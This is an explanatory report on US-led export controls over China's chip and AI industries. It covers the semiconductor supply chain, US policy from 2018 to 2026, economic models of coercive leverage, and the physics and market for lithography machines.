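# Chokepoint technologies in US-led restrictions on China's chip and AI industries, and the role of allied coordination

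## How AI chips are made and how the restrictions on China began

A chokepoint technology is an input that few suppliers control, that buyers cannot soon replace, and whose loss would seriously harm them. Making advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several such inputs, and a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany supply nearly all of them. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its limits on what Chinese companies can buy from this supply chain. Because American firms do not make all of these inputs, the US government has also pressed its allies to put matching limits on their own companies. Some have agreed in part, and several now object to further pressure.

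### From a design to a data centre

An AI processor is a piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs these processors but owns no chip factory. Its yearly filing for investors, *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting Proxy Statement and Form 10-K* (2026), lists the companies that do the rest of the work.

Nvidia's engineers begin by deciding what a chip must do. They then design its circuits, turn the design into a physical layout, and check that the layout will work as intended. Engineers drew their designs by hand until the 1970s, but chips now have billions of components and require electronic design automation (EDA) software. American firms held 96 per cent of the EDA market in 2019, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021). Designers also license ready-made blocks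 of circuitry, known as core intellectual property, mostly from American and European firms.

The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's foundries include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. Foundries buy wafers, thin discs sliced from a cylinder of silicon, and Japanese firms sell more than half of the world's supply. Inside the factory, or "fab", machines build the chip up in layers. For each layer, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a film, which is then covered with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and parts of the photoresist dissolve in that pattern. Etching tools then cut the pattern into the film underneath, though for some layers a machine embeds atoms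 in the material instead. Other tools clean off the leftover photoresist and polish the surface flat, and the cycle starts again. A chip can have dozens of layers, and a single error in one can ruin the chip, so inspection tools check the wafer throughout.

The industry names each generation, or node, of this process after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means smaller features and more transistors in the same area. US rules treat logic chips, which perform calculations, as advanced at roughly 16/14 nanometres and below. Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC nonetheless held 73 per cent of the foundry market in the first quarter of that year, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint Research.

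A fast processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor for this purpose. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States.

The next stage is packaging. The wafer is sawn into separate chips, and a packaging firm mounts, encloses and tests each one. Khan and colleagues judged this labour-intensive work to have the lowest barriers to entry in the chain, and Chinese firms did best at this stage. AI processors need much more difficult packaging. Nvidia relies on CoWoS, a TSMC process that sets the processor and its memory stacks close together on a shared base, so the most demanding packaging also depends on Taiwan.

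Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the final products. One Nvidia system combines 72 AI processors and 36 general-purpose processors in a single rack, and a large data centre holds many racks. Ordinary shortages can delay sales even without government involvement. Nvidia has at times waited more than 12 months for supplies, and it warns investors that the lack of one component can delay the sale of a finished product.

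The shares below are estimates by Khan and colleagues for 2019, and they assign each firm to the country of its headquarters.

| Stage or input | Share of the industry's value | Largest suppliers | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Core intellectual property | 0.9% | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
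| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Factory equipment | 14.9% | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Wafer manufacture | 38.4% | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |

These figures cover all kinds of chips, so they overstate US strength in manufacturing. Its 33 per cent includes Intel, which at the time made leading-edge chips to its own designs, and the country had no leading-edge foundry. Sales are also a poor guide to importance. Design software accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the industry's value, but nobody can lay out a modern chip without it.

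### Why so few firms remain

This concentration came mostly from rising costs, and no government planned it. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at 180 nanometres or below, a generation that reached mass production in 1999. The count fell to 48 at 90 nanometres and 16 at 22 nanometres. At 5 nanometres, the newest generation in 2020, it was three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel, though Intel's capacity was still only planned.

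By then a leading-edge factory cost more than $10 billion to build, with equipment making up as much as 80 per cent of that. A company has to spend this money before it sells any chips, and can earn it back only by selling enormous volumes. The market can therefore support fewer factories with each new generation of chips.

The number of equipment makers shrank even more. Only two firms, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nanometres or below. Only ASML sold the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

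Advanced chipmaking takes know-how as well as money. In a January 2021 policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Khan wrote that this know-how clusters in the places that already lead. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, got as far as small-scale production at 14 nanometres, about five years behind the leaders. Khan and Flynn write that it needed heavy subsidies, stolen intellectual property and perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry to get there.

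### Export controls and licences

An export control is a legal rule that bars goods, software or know-how from going to a given destination or user without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS can control a technology, so that anyone who ships it to China needs a licence. It can also control exports to particular customers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive specified items only under licence.

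A licence requirement still allows exports that officials approve, so its effect depends largely on how they treat applications. They normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each sale on its merits under case-by-case review. SMIC and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, were both on the Entity List by the end of 2020, but BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to them between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). For SMIC, BIS restricted technology for nodes below 10 nanometres and required no licence at 14 nanometres and above.

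The Congressional Research Service also described the aims that successive administrations have given for the controls. They want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work, citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state puts commercial technology to military use. They also want to slow China's progress in AI and its effort to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and to keep American firms ahead. These aims can conflict, because when Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, it loses revenue and a Chinese competitor gains an opening. Some people in Washington therefore argue for selling more. Others reply that Beijing set out to replace foreign suppliers in 2014, years before the controls, and would continue whatever Nvidia sold.

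### The argument of Khan and Flynn

The case for concentrating on equipment goes back to the April 2020 paper by Khan and Flynn. They argued that China could build and run advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the machines.

The argument for the restrictions began with the uses of leading-edge chips, which include weapons design, code-breaking and mass surveillance. If only democracies can make these chips, they can decide who gets them for those purposes. The world also has room for only a few leading-edge factories, so a subsidised Chinese one would push out a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States.

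China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. SMIC's subsidies came to more than 40 per cent of its revenue, against roughly 1 to 3 per cent for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. But the spending favoured factories over the equipment used in them. Of the first $12.7 billion that one state fund had spent by 2017, 65 per cent went to factories and 8 per cent to equipment and materials. Chinese firms made about 2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, while firms in the three supplier countries made over 90 per cent. If those countries stopped selling to China, its subsidies could buy little of the equipment its factories needed.

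Khan and Flynn proposed denying China lithography machines able to make features of 45 nanometres or less, along with other equipment that the three countries dominate. They expected this to cost the sellers almost nothing in the long run. World demand for chips does not depend on where the factories are, so an equipment maker that lost an order in China would replace it with one from somewhere else, such as Taiwan or Texas. They forecast that China's share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent as its existing machines wore out. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, they forecast a fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent.

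The plan needs all three governments to act together. If one of them keeps allowing sales, its firms take the orders that the others have given up, which trade officials call backfill. A less obvious problem is that Khan and Flynn called China's prospects of building a full equipment industry of its own "bleak" partly because Beijing was then spending so little on equipment. A government that has just lost its foreign supply has every reason to spend more. They also had other grounds, such as the shortage of experienced engineers and the head start of the leading firms, which more money would not quickly overcome.

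Their capacity forecast was never fairly tested, because no government withheld everything from 45 nanometres down. In 2022, BIS set its limit for logic chips at 16/14 nanometres. In the older generations that stayed unrestricted, Chinese capacity grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the global total, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

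Later policy also departed from the plan on sales of finished chips. Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep selling them to China for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories would still face foreign competition at home. Khan repeated the advice in his brief for CSET. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted the most powerful AI chips as well as chipmaking machines. Restricting chips limits China's computing power at once, whereas a ban on machines alone takes years to have an effect. The chip restrictions also give Chinese buyers a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

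### US policy from 2018 to 2026

Until 2022 BIS worked mainly by naming Chinese companies. After that it increasingly controlled whole classes of technology for the country as a whole. In outline, with the dates up to September 2025 mostly from the Congressional Research Service:

- 2018 to April 2020: While Washington began to tighten its own controls, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV equipment to China, a decision that Khan and Flynn welcomed as a start on their approach.
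- May 2020: BIS widened its foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, to cover chips that any firm made for Huawei with such technology.
- October 2022: BIS put controls on advanced AI chips for China, on supercomputing uses, and on equipment for making advanced chips.
- 2023: BIS extended the controls in October to chips that Nvidia had modified to fall just under the 2022 limits, after Japan in July and the Netherlands in September had brought in licence rules of their own for chipmaking equipment, by the timeline of Caixin Global (2025).
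- December 2024: BIS added HBM and further types of equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January to May 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers, and the next administration withdrew it four months later.
- August 2025 to January 2026: BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, President Trump announced in December that the stronger H200 could follow, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) relates, and on 15 January BIS moved certain advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, a change that the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.
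- April to December 2026: Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would bring allies' equipment controls, above all Dutch and Japanese ones, into line with American rules, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), and by early December the annual defence bill contained it, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

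## How leverage over a technology is measured

The MATCH Act rests on the assumption that China would suffer far more if Dutch and Japanese firms joined American firms in withholding their machines. Economists and political scientists have tried to quantify such assumptions by estimating leverage, which is the harm a government can threaten to do to a target by withholding something, compared with the harm it would do to itself.

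### Trade dependence as power

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces the modern study of the subject to Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman wanted to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. Germany bought a large share of the exports of several small farming countries in south-eastern Europe, while each of them supplied only a small share of Germany's imports. Both sides gained from the trade, but ending it would have hurt the small countries far more, which gave Germany leverage over them.

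Hirschman also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. The usual modern version adds up the squares of the partners' shares, so a country that buys everything from one partner scores 1 and a country that buys equally from four scores 0.25. Economists now mostly apply it to competition between firms. The index is an incomplete gauge of leverage because it doesn't measure how easily a buyer could switch suppliers or how much the buyer makes at home.

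Trade shares also don't show how a network is structured. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. They called the second power the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. A state that hosts a hub can use it this way only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In chipmaking, several of the hubs are companies in allied countries, so the US government has to work through those countries' governments or find its own legal authority over the companies.

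Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, set three conditions for a chokepoint in his book *Chokepoints* (2025). One country or group of allies must dominate the supply, buyers must have no substitute available soon, and a cut-off must hurt the target much more than the country that imposes it. A large market share alone isn't enough. A country that sewed 90 per cent of the world's T-shirts would have little leverage, because factories elsewhere could take over the work within months. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) also count a supplier's share within the target economy, which can differ from its share of the world market.

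### When a target gives in

Clayton and his co-authors treat coercion as a bargain that the target is free to refuse. A government demands something costly of a foreign firm or government and threatens to withhold an input if it refuses. Without the input, the target would have to use the next-best substitute, so it complies only if complying costs less than that loss.

Clayton and colleagues define power as the most that someone can extract from a target by making a threat. Suppose that losing a supplier's machines would cost a chipmaker $10 billion, even after it bought the best available replacements. The chipmaker would accept a demand that cost it $8 billion but refuse one that cost $12 billion, so the most that anyone could extract by threatening to cut it off is $10 billion. Clayton and colleagues give the example of ASML, writing that the threat to withhold its lithography machines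 from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

A government can demand more from a target by threatening several things at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of suspending a target's access to both dollar payments and semiconductors if it refuses any one demand. According to the paper, the sectors that help most with such threats supply inputs that are widely used, add a lot of value for the buyer and have poor substitutes.

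The ceiling has to be compared with what the target would lose by complying, which depends on how much its government values whatever it would have to give up. In *Comment*, a reply to the 2025 paper, the political scientist Frieden (2026) doubts that outsiders can know this, because governments choose their words and actions strategically and neither reveals their goals. Frieden also points to politics in the country making the threat. A good that matters greatly to the target may be especially profitable for the firms that export it, and they will lobby against a ban. If the target expects them to win, it has little reason to give in.

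The model fits some parts of US chip policy better than others. The US does threaten foreign companies in this way, since they must follow American rules or risk losing American technology. But it has mostly imposed restrictions on China outright. Keeping advanced chips out of Chinese weapons does not require Beijing to concede anything, so the relevant measure is which chips China can no longer get or make. Lost profits are at best a rough guide to that.

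### The formula

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive a formula for the threatened loss. In their model, producers in the target country lose some suppliers and then choose all their other inputs afresh to keep costs down. With simpler letters than the paper's, the formula is:

$$
\text{Power}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G}E_G\,\frac{1}{1-h_G}\,\log\left[1-F_G+F_G\,(1-w_G)^{\frac{h_G-1}{s_G-1}}\right]
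$$

- *Power* is the fall in the profits of the target's producers, in logarithmic points, which for small losses are close to percentages.
- *G* is a sector. The main calculation has two, finance and everything else, and the formula adds up the losses from both.
- *E* is the share of the producers' input spending that goes to the sector.
- *F* is the share of that spending that goes to foreign suppliers.
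- *w* is the coalition share, here the part of those foreign purchases that comes from countries willing to withhold together.
- *s* is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, a number for how easily a buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. Higher means easier.
- *h* is the same kind of number for replacing foreign products with domestic ones.
- *β* describes how output responds when a producer increases all its inputs. At the paper's value of 0.8, 10 per cent more of every input yields about 8 per cent more output. The fraction in front of the sum then equals 4, so a 1 per cent rise in input costs takes roughly 4 per cent off profits.

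If the target imports nothing, *F* is zero, the bracket equals one and its logarithm is zero, so power is zero. Power grows as the coalition share rises and as substitution becomes harder.

The paper applies the formula to trade and production data for 2019, with *s* set at 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance. It compares the United States alone with a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Finance was an important source of American power, and the coalition supplied more than 80 or 90 per cent of the foreign financial services that many countries buy. China's power came almost entirely from manufactured goods. Of the 13 countries charted as targets of the American coalition, China is the least exposed, as expected for a very large economy that produces most of its own inputs. Any strong leverage over China therefore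 has to come from particular goods that it cannot make, which a formula with two sectors cannot identify.

### A worked example

The role of the coalition share is easiest to follow for a single imported input with no domestic version. When some suppliers withdraw, the buyer's cost of obtaining the input rises by the factor

$$
(1-w)^{-\frac{1}{s-1}}
$$

The example below uses hypothetical numbers. Country A supplies 50 per cent of the input, country B 30 per cent and country C 15 per cent. The last 5 per cent comes from a country that will not join the restrictions. When *s* is 3, the factor is one divided by the square root of the share that remains on sale.

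| Countries that withhold | Coalition share | Cost multiplies by, if s = 3 | Cost multiplies by, if s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| A and B | 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| A, B and C | 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Country C has the smallest share of the three, yet it doubles the buyer's cost by joining. Had it acted alone, it would have raised the cost by less than 9 per cent. C's contribution is large because so little supply remains once it has joined, which is why the last allies to join a coalition matter most. For the same reason, a nearly complete coalition is fragile. If C leaves, the factor drops from 4.5 to 2.2, and if A leaves, it drops to 1.3. Every member can therefore greatly weaken the coalition by leaving, and can demand a lot in return for staying.

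A target can exploit this too. If it finds or builds an alternative that cuts the coalition's share from 95 to 85 per cent, the factor falls from 4.5 to 2.6. The effect is stronger in finance, where substitution is harder. At the elasticity Clayton and colleagues use, a coalition whose share of supply falls from 90 to 80 per cent multiplies the buyer's cost by about 8 instead of 19. They conclude that a country can gain a good deal of security from a modest shift in its purchases if it picks the right inputs.

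Substitution becomes easier over some years as buyers redesign their products, test other suppliers and train engineers. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect. If *s* rises from 3 to 6, the full coalition multiplies the cost by 1.8, less than A and B together did at the start. Indigenisation, the replacement of foreign suppliers by domestic ones, also lowers the coalition's share. Russia, for example, prepared after it seized Crimea in 2014 by building up its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues believe this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

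Two assumptions make the example a poor guide to the first months of a cut-off. First, the formula assumes the target is too small to affect world prices, so the remaining suppliers can serve it without charging more. But China is one of the largest buyers of chipmaking machines, and a supplier with 5 per cent of the market could not fill the gap quickly at any price. Second, the formula assumes *s* is above 1. At or below 1, losing any one supplier stops production, which may describe a factory that has just lost a machine it cannot run without.

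### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several teams have measured power between pairs of countries. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) uses the difference between how much each country depends on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Production in its model uses only labour, so there are no supply chains in which a missing part could stop a factory further down the line.

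Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, include supply chains, so a shortage of one input reduces output both at the factories that use it and at their customers. They start from the OECD's input-output table for 2022, which records what each of 50 industries in 80 economies buys from all the others. They then simulate cutting trade between one pair of countries at a time, 3,160 pairs in all, and calculate how much economic activity each side loses. They assume that prices stay fixed, that a tenth of the banned trade continues anyway, and that 30 per cent of the rest finds no new buyer or seller.

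In a complete break between the United States and China, China would lose 1.37 per cent of its economic activity and the United States 0.56 per cent. By this measure, which treats the country that would lose less as the stronger side, the United States is stronger than all 79 of its partners, and China is stronger than 78. In the median pair, one country would lose a share of its economy more than four times as large as the other's. The country with the trade surplus is the stronger side in only 54 per cent of pairs, so the trade balance hardly matters.

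To test the measure, Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 36 cases between 1998 and 2022 in which governments began to restrict trade in goods. The government that moved first was the stronger side in 32 of them. The United States and China account for 17 of the cases and were almost certain to be the stronger side in those, because they are stronger than nearly everyone. But other governments were also the stronger side in 16 of their 19 cases. This is decent evidence about who starts such disputes, but not about whether the targets gave in.

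Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, define power as the percentage of GDP that the target loses for each per cent that the sender loses, under whichever disruption makes that ratio largest. In their example, the sender has 70 workers and the target has 50. The sender cuts its shipments of one input by a tenth, which idles one of its own workers and five of the target's. The sender loses 1.4 per cent of its GDP and the target loses 10 per cent, so the sender's power is 7. Reversing the calculation gives the target a power of one-seventh. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate these ratios for real countries.

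Elliott and Jackson also prove that a country does the most damage relative to its own loss by restricting a single technology, provided that no product feeds back into its own supply chain and no flow of goods stops completely. Chipmaking meets neither condition, because the machines that make chips contain chips and the United States bans some sales outright. When flows stop completely, a combination of restrictions can do more damage, relative to the loss of the country imposing them, than any one of them alone.

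Elliott and Jackson also show that a shortage does much more damage before firms have had time to adjust. In the long run, a 5 per cent shortfall in integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion, costs roughly 5 per cent of that market, or $25 billion. In the short run, it holds up every product that needs the chips, and costs 5 per cent of $5 trillion in final goods, or $250 billion. Earlier studies they cite found a similar pattern, in which firms behaved as if they could not replace a missing input at all over a single quarter, but had begun to find substitutes over a year.

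Governments seem to aim at chokepoints. *Discussion of "Geoeconomic Pressure"* (Simonovska, 2026) summarises a study by Clayton, Maggiori, Schreger and others that used a language model to find American firms whose earnings calls or analyst reports mentioned export controls. The study compared these firms with a measure of US power over China in each industry, based on trade in 2018. Firms in the industries where the US had the most leverage were about 2.8 times as likely to face export controls as firms in the median industry. This correlation cannot show whether Washington picked those industries for their leverage or for their military uses.

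### What trade data miss

All of these estimates use categories that are far too broad for chip technology. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model has 50 industries and treats products from the same industry as interchangeable, so a manufacturer in the model that loses an advanced processor from Taiwan can make up much of the loss with other electronics from elsewhere. This helps to explain why, in the model, a break between China and Taiwan reduces Taiwan's economic activity by 7.43 per cent and China's by only 0.63 per cent, although Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The Netherlands, the only source of EUV lithography machines, ranks 13th among the 25 largest economies in trade-weighted power, behind Spain and Saudi Arabia.

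A broad trade category can hide a coalition's control of a critical part. Suppose the part makes up 1 per cent of the category's value, and the coalition supplies 95 per cent of the part and 30 per cent of everything else. The coalition's share of the whole category is then about 31 per cent. With *s* at 3, that share implies that the buyer's cost is multiplied by 1.2, but the true figure for the part is 4.5. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge this problem in measuring China's leverage, since broad sectors can hide its control of rare earths.

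These models also weight inputs by what buyers spend on them, a fault that finer categories would not fix. A cheap but indispensable input such as design software therefore counts for little. Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Lawrence Summers, who described the same mistake using electricity. Electricity is only about 4 per cent of the economy, so the usual reasoning would wrongly imply that a country that lost 80 per cent of its electricity would lose no more than 3 per cent of its output.

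The elasticity of substitution is uncertain too. Economists estimate it from past changes in prices and trade, and nobody has such a record for a machine that only one company sells. Pressure can also change the elasticity by prompting the target to develop substitutes. Frieden notes that Nazi Germany developed polyurethane to replace rubber. An estimate made before a control is imposed may therefore overstate how long the leverage will last, and there is no good way to tell in advance by how much.

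### Tests for a single technology

For a particular machine or material, analysts therefore rely on more practical tests. The most basic is how long the target would need to make or find a replacement that works in a factory, not just in a laboratory. From that time they subtract how long the target's existing stock would last. A chipmaker with a two-year supply of a chemical could keep producing for two years after being cut off, and a government that debates a control in public gives buyers time to stockpile.

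A ban on new machines leaves installed ones running, so it causes a real shortage only once those wear out. If a replacement takes eight years to develop and the existing machines last five, the shortage lasts three years. Withholding spare parts and repairs can lengthen it.

US export rules also include a test of foreign availability. An item meets it if buyers can get a product of comparable quality outside the United States, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. In February 2015 BIS found that certain plasma etching machines met the test because a Chinese company was making comparable ones. The control on the American machines was costing US firms sales without denying China the technology. BIS has since controlled more advanced etching tools, so the result depends on which machine BIS tests. It also depends on allies, because a comparable Japanese machine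 counts as foreign availability until Japan restricts it.

Bans vary just as much in how easily they can be enforced. A lithography machine is huge, needs its maker's engineers to install it, and has only a handful of possible buyers, while an AI chip fits in a suitcase. Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that losses are roughly proportional to the amount of trade a ban stops. If half of the banned trade leaked through, instead of the tenth they assume, their estimated losses would fall by a little under half.

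Another source is China's own accounts of its weaknesses, which list individual products. Between April and July 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, ran 35 articles on technologies for which China depended on foreigners. The series began days after Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers. It covered lithography machines, photoresist, ultra-precision polishing and industrial software, including chip-design software, as well as products from other industries, such as bearing steel and heavy gas turbines.

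A list like this is more candid than most official statements, but a newspaper that wants more money for research has reason to exaggerate the gaps. It also goes out of date quickly, and none of the 35 articles was about high-bandwidth memory, which the United States put under export controls in 2024. The list also had consequences in China, where officials began to treat foreign restrictions as a guide to what to fund. In September 2020 Bai Chunli, then president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would turn the American list of restricted technologies into its own list of research tasks, including lithography machines.

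## Lithography machines

Lithography machines have been among the hardest items on Bai Chunli's 2020 list to replace. Chinese chip factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025 but only 18 per cent of their lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The factories depend almost entirely on ASML for machines that can make AI processors.

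### How wavelength and lens limit the pattern

A lithography machine uses a lens to project a reduced image of a photomask's pattern onto a small patch of a wafer. The stage under the wafer then moves so the machine can expose the next patch. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align each layer with the one below to within 2.5 nanometres, a measure of accuracy called overlay.

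Light spreads out as it passes through the openings in a mask, and finer openings spread it more widely. The lens has to catch enough of that light to rebuild the pattern on the wafer. Light of a shorter wavelength spreads less, and a lens that accepts light from a wider range of angles catches more of it. The numerical aperture measures that range. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is

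$$
\text{smallest feature}=k_1\times\frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}
$$

"Feature" here means the width of one line in a row of evenly spaced lines and gaps. Engineers often quote the pitch instead, which is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, or twice the width. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as the lighting angle, mask design and photoresist quality. Engineers have spent decades lowering it, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

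The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35. With *k*₁ at 0.28, such a machine can print lines about 40 nanometres wide:

$$
0.28\times\frac{193}{1.35}\approx 40\text{ nm}
$$

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With a numerical aperture of 0.33 and *k*₁ at 0.32, the limit is about 13 nanometres:

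$$
0.32\times\frac{13.5}{0.33}\approx 13\text{ nm}
$$

The EUV machine produces a finer image because its wavelength is 14 times shorter, which more than offsets the coarsening caused by an aperture only a quarter as large.

The short wavelength also makes the machine hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors that take months to make. Lasers produce the light by hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML's most advanced systems weigh 180 tons, and an EUV machine costs around $250 million.

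### Getting smaller features from older machines

The names of chip generations no longer match any measurement on the chip. In TSMC's "5-nanometre" generation, the tightest wires have a pitch of 28 nanometres, so each is about 14 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print these wires in one exposure, but a factory using an immersion machine has to pattern the same layer more than once.

The simplest way to make lines closer together than one exposure can print them is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the ones in between. Another method needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The factory prints them far apart, coats their sides with a thin film and etches away the originals, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line. Repeating the process produces four lines for each one printed.

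SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, considers this quadruple patterning about as far as DUV can go economically. TSMC and SMIC both used it to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. SemiAnalysis calculates that quadruple patterning could also produce the 28-nanometre pitch of TSMC's next generation. The factory would start with a pitch four times as large, 112 nanometres, so the machine would have to print lines 56 nanometres wide. That requires a *k*₁ of 0.39, which is easier to achieve than the 0.28 used above. The lack of EUV therefore makes chips beyond 7 nanometres expensive for China, but not impossible.

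Much of the expense comes from extra steps. The thin walls form a plain grid, and the factory needs further exposures to cut the grid into circuits. A 7-nanometre process that uses only DUV needs roughly 19 masks for the transistors and the first two layers of wiring, while a comparable process with EUV needs about 10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Each mask requires another pass through the lithography machine, so a machine that handles 330 wafers an hour can take only about 17 wafers an hour through all 19 passes.

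Extra steps also create more chances for error, because a small misalignment between two exposures can ruin the lines. SemiAnalysis has estimated the defect density of SMIC's 7-nanometre process at about 0.14 per square centimetre, around double the figure for TSMC's 5- and 6-nanometre processes. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any is *e*<sup>−(defect density × chip area)</sup>. For a large AI processor of 6 square centimetres, that gives 43 per cent good chips at a density of 0.14 and 66 per cent at 0.07. Patterning explains only part of this gap, since SMIC also has less experience than TSMC.

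Chipmakers that have a choice are moving to EUV. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing repeated patterning with single EUV exposures because these cost less.

### ASML and its suppliers

ASML, still the only maker of EUV machines, sold 48 of them in 2025, along with 279 DUV machines, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Nikon is the only other established maker of immersion DUV machines, but ASML has 98.7 per cent of that market, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). Nikon sold eleven 193-nanometre immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the following year.

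The Dutch government therefore controls nearly all of today's supply by itself. Japan's cooperation matters mainly because of what Nikon might sell in the future. Nikon plans to deliver a prototype of a new immersion machine to a major chipmaker by 2027, and might take over ASML's sales in China if ASML had to leave.

ASML in turn relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. The German company Zeiss has been ASML's only source of projection optics since 1983. ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them, and the subsidiary supplies its EUV parts only to ASML. Trumpf, also German, supplies the lasers for EUV. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources. Cymer also makes lasers for DUV machines, competing with Japan's Gigaphoton.

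ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are also chokepoints. Both already led the world in their fields before work on EUV began. A Chinese company that wants to copy an ASML machine also has to match their technology or obtain their parts.

### What China can still buy

No customer in China has ever bought an EUV machine. ASML needs a licence to export its more advanced immersion models, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The controls have blocked many of these shipments and limit which Chinese factories may import such machines. SMIC, for example, can no longer get new immersion machines from ASML.

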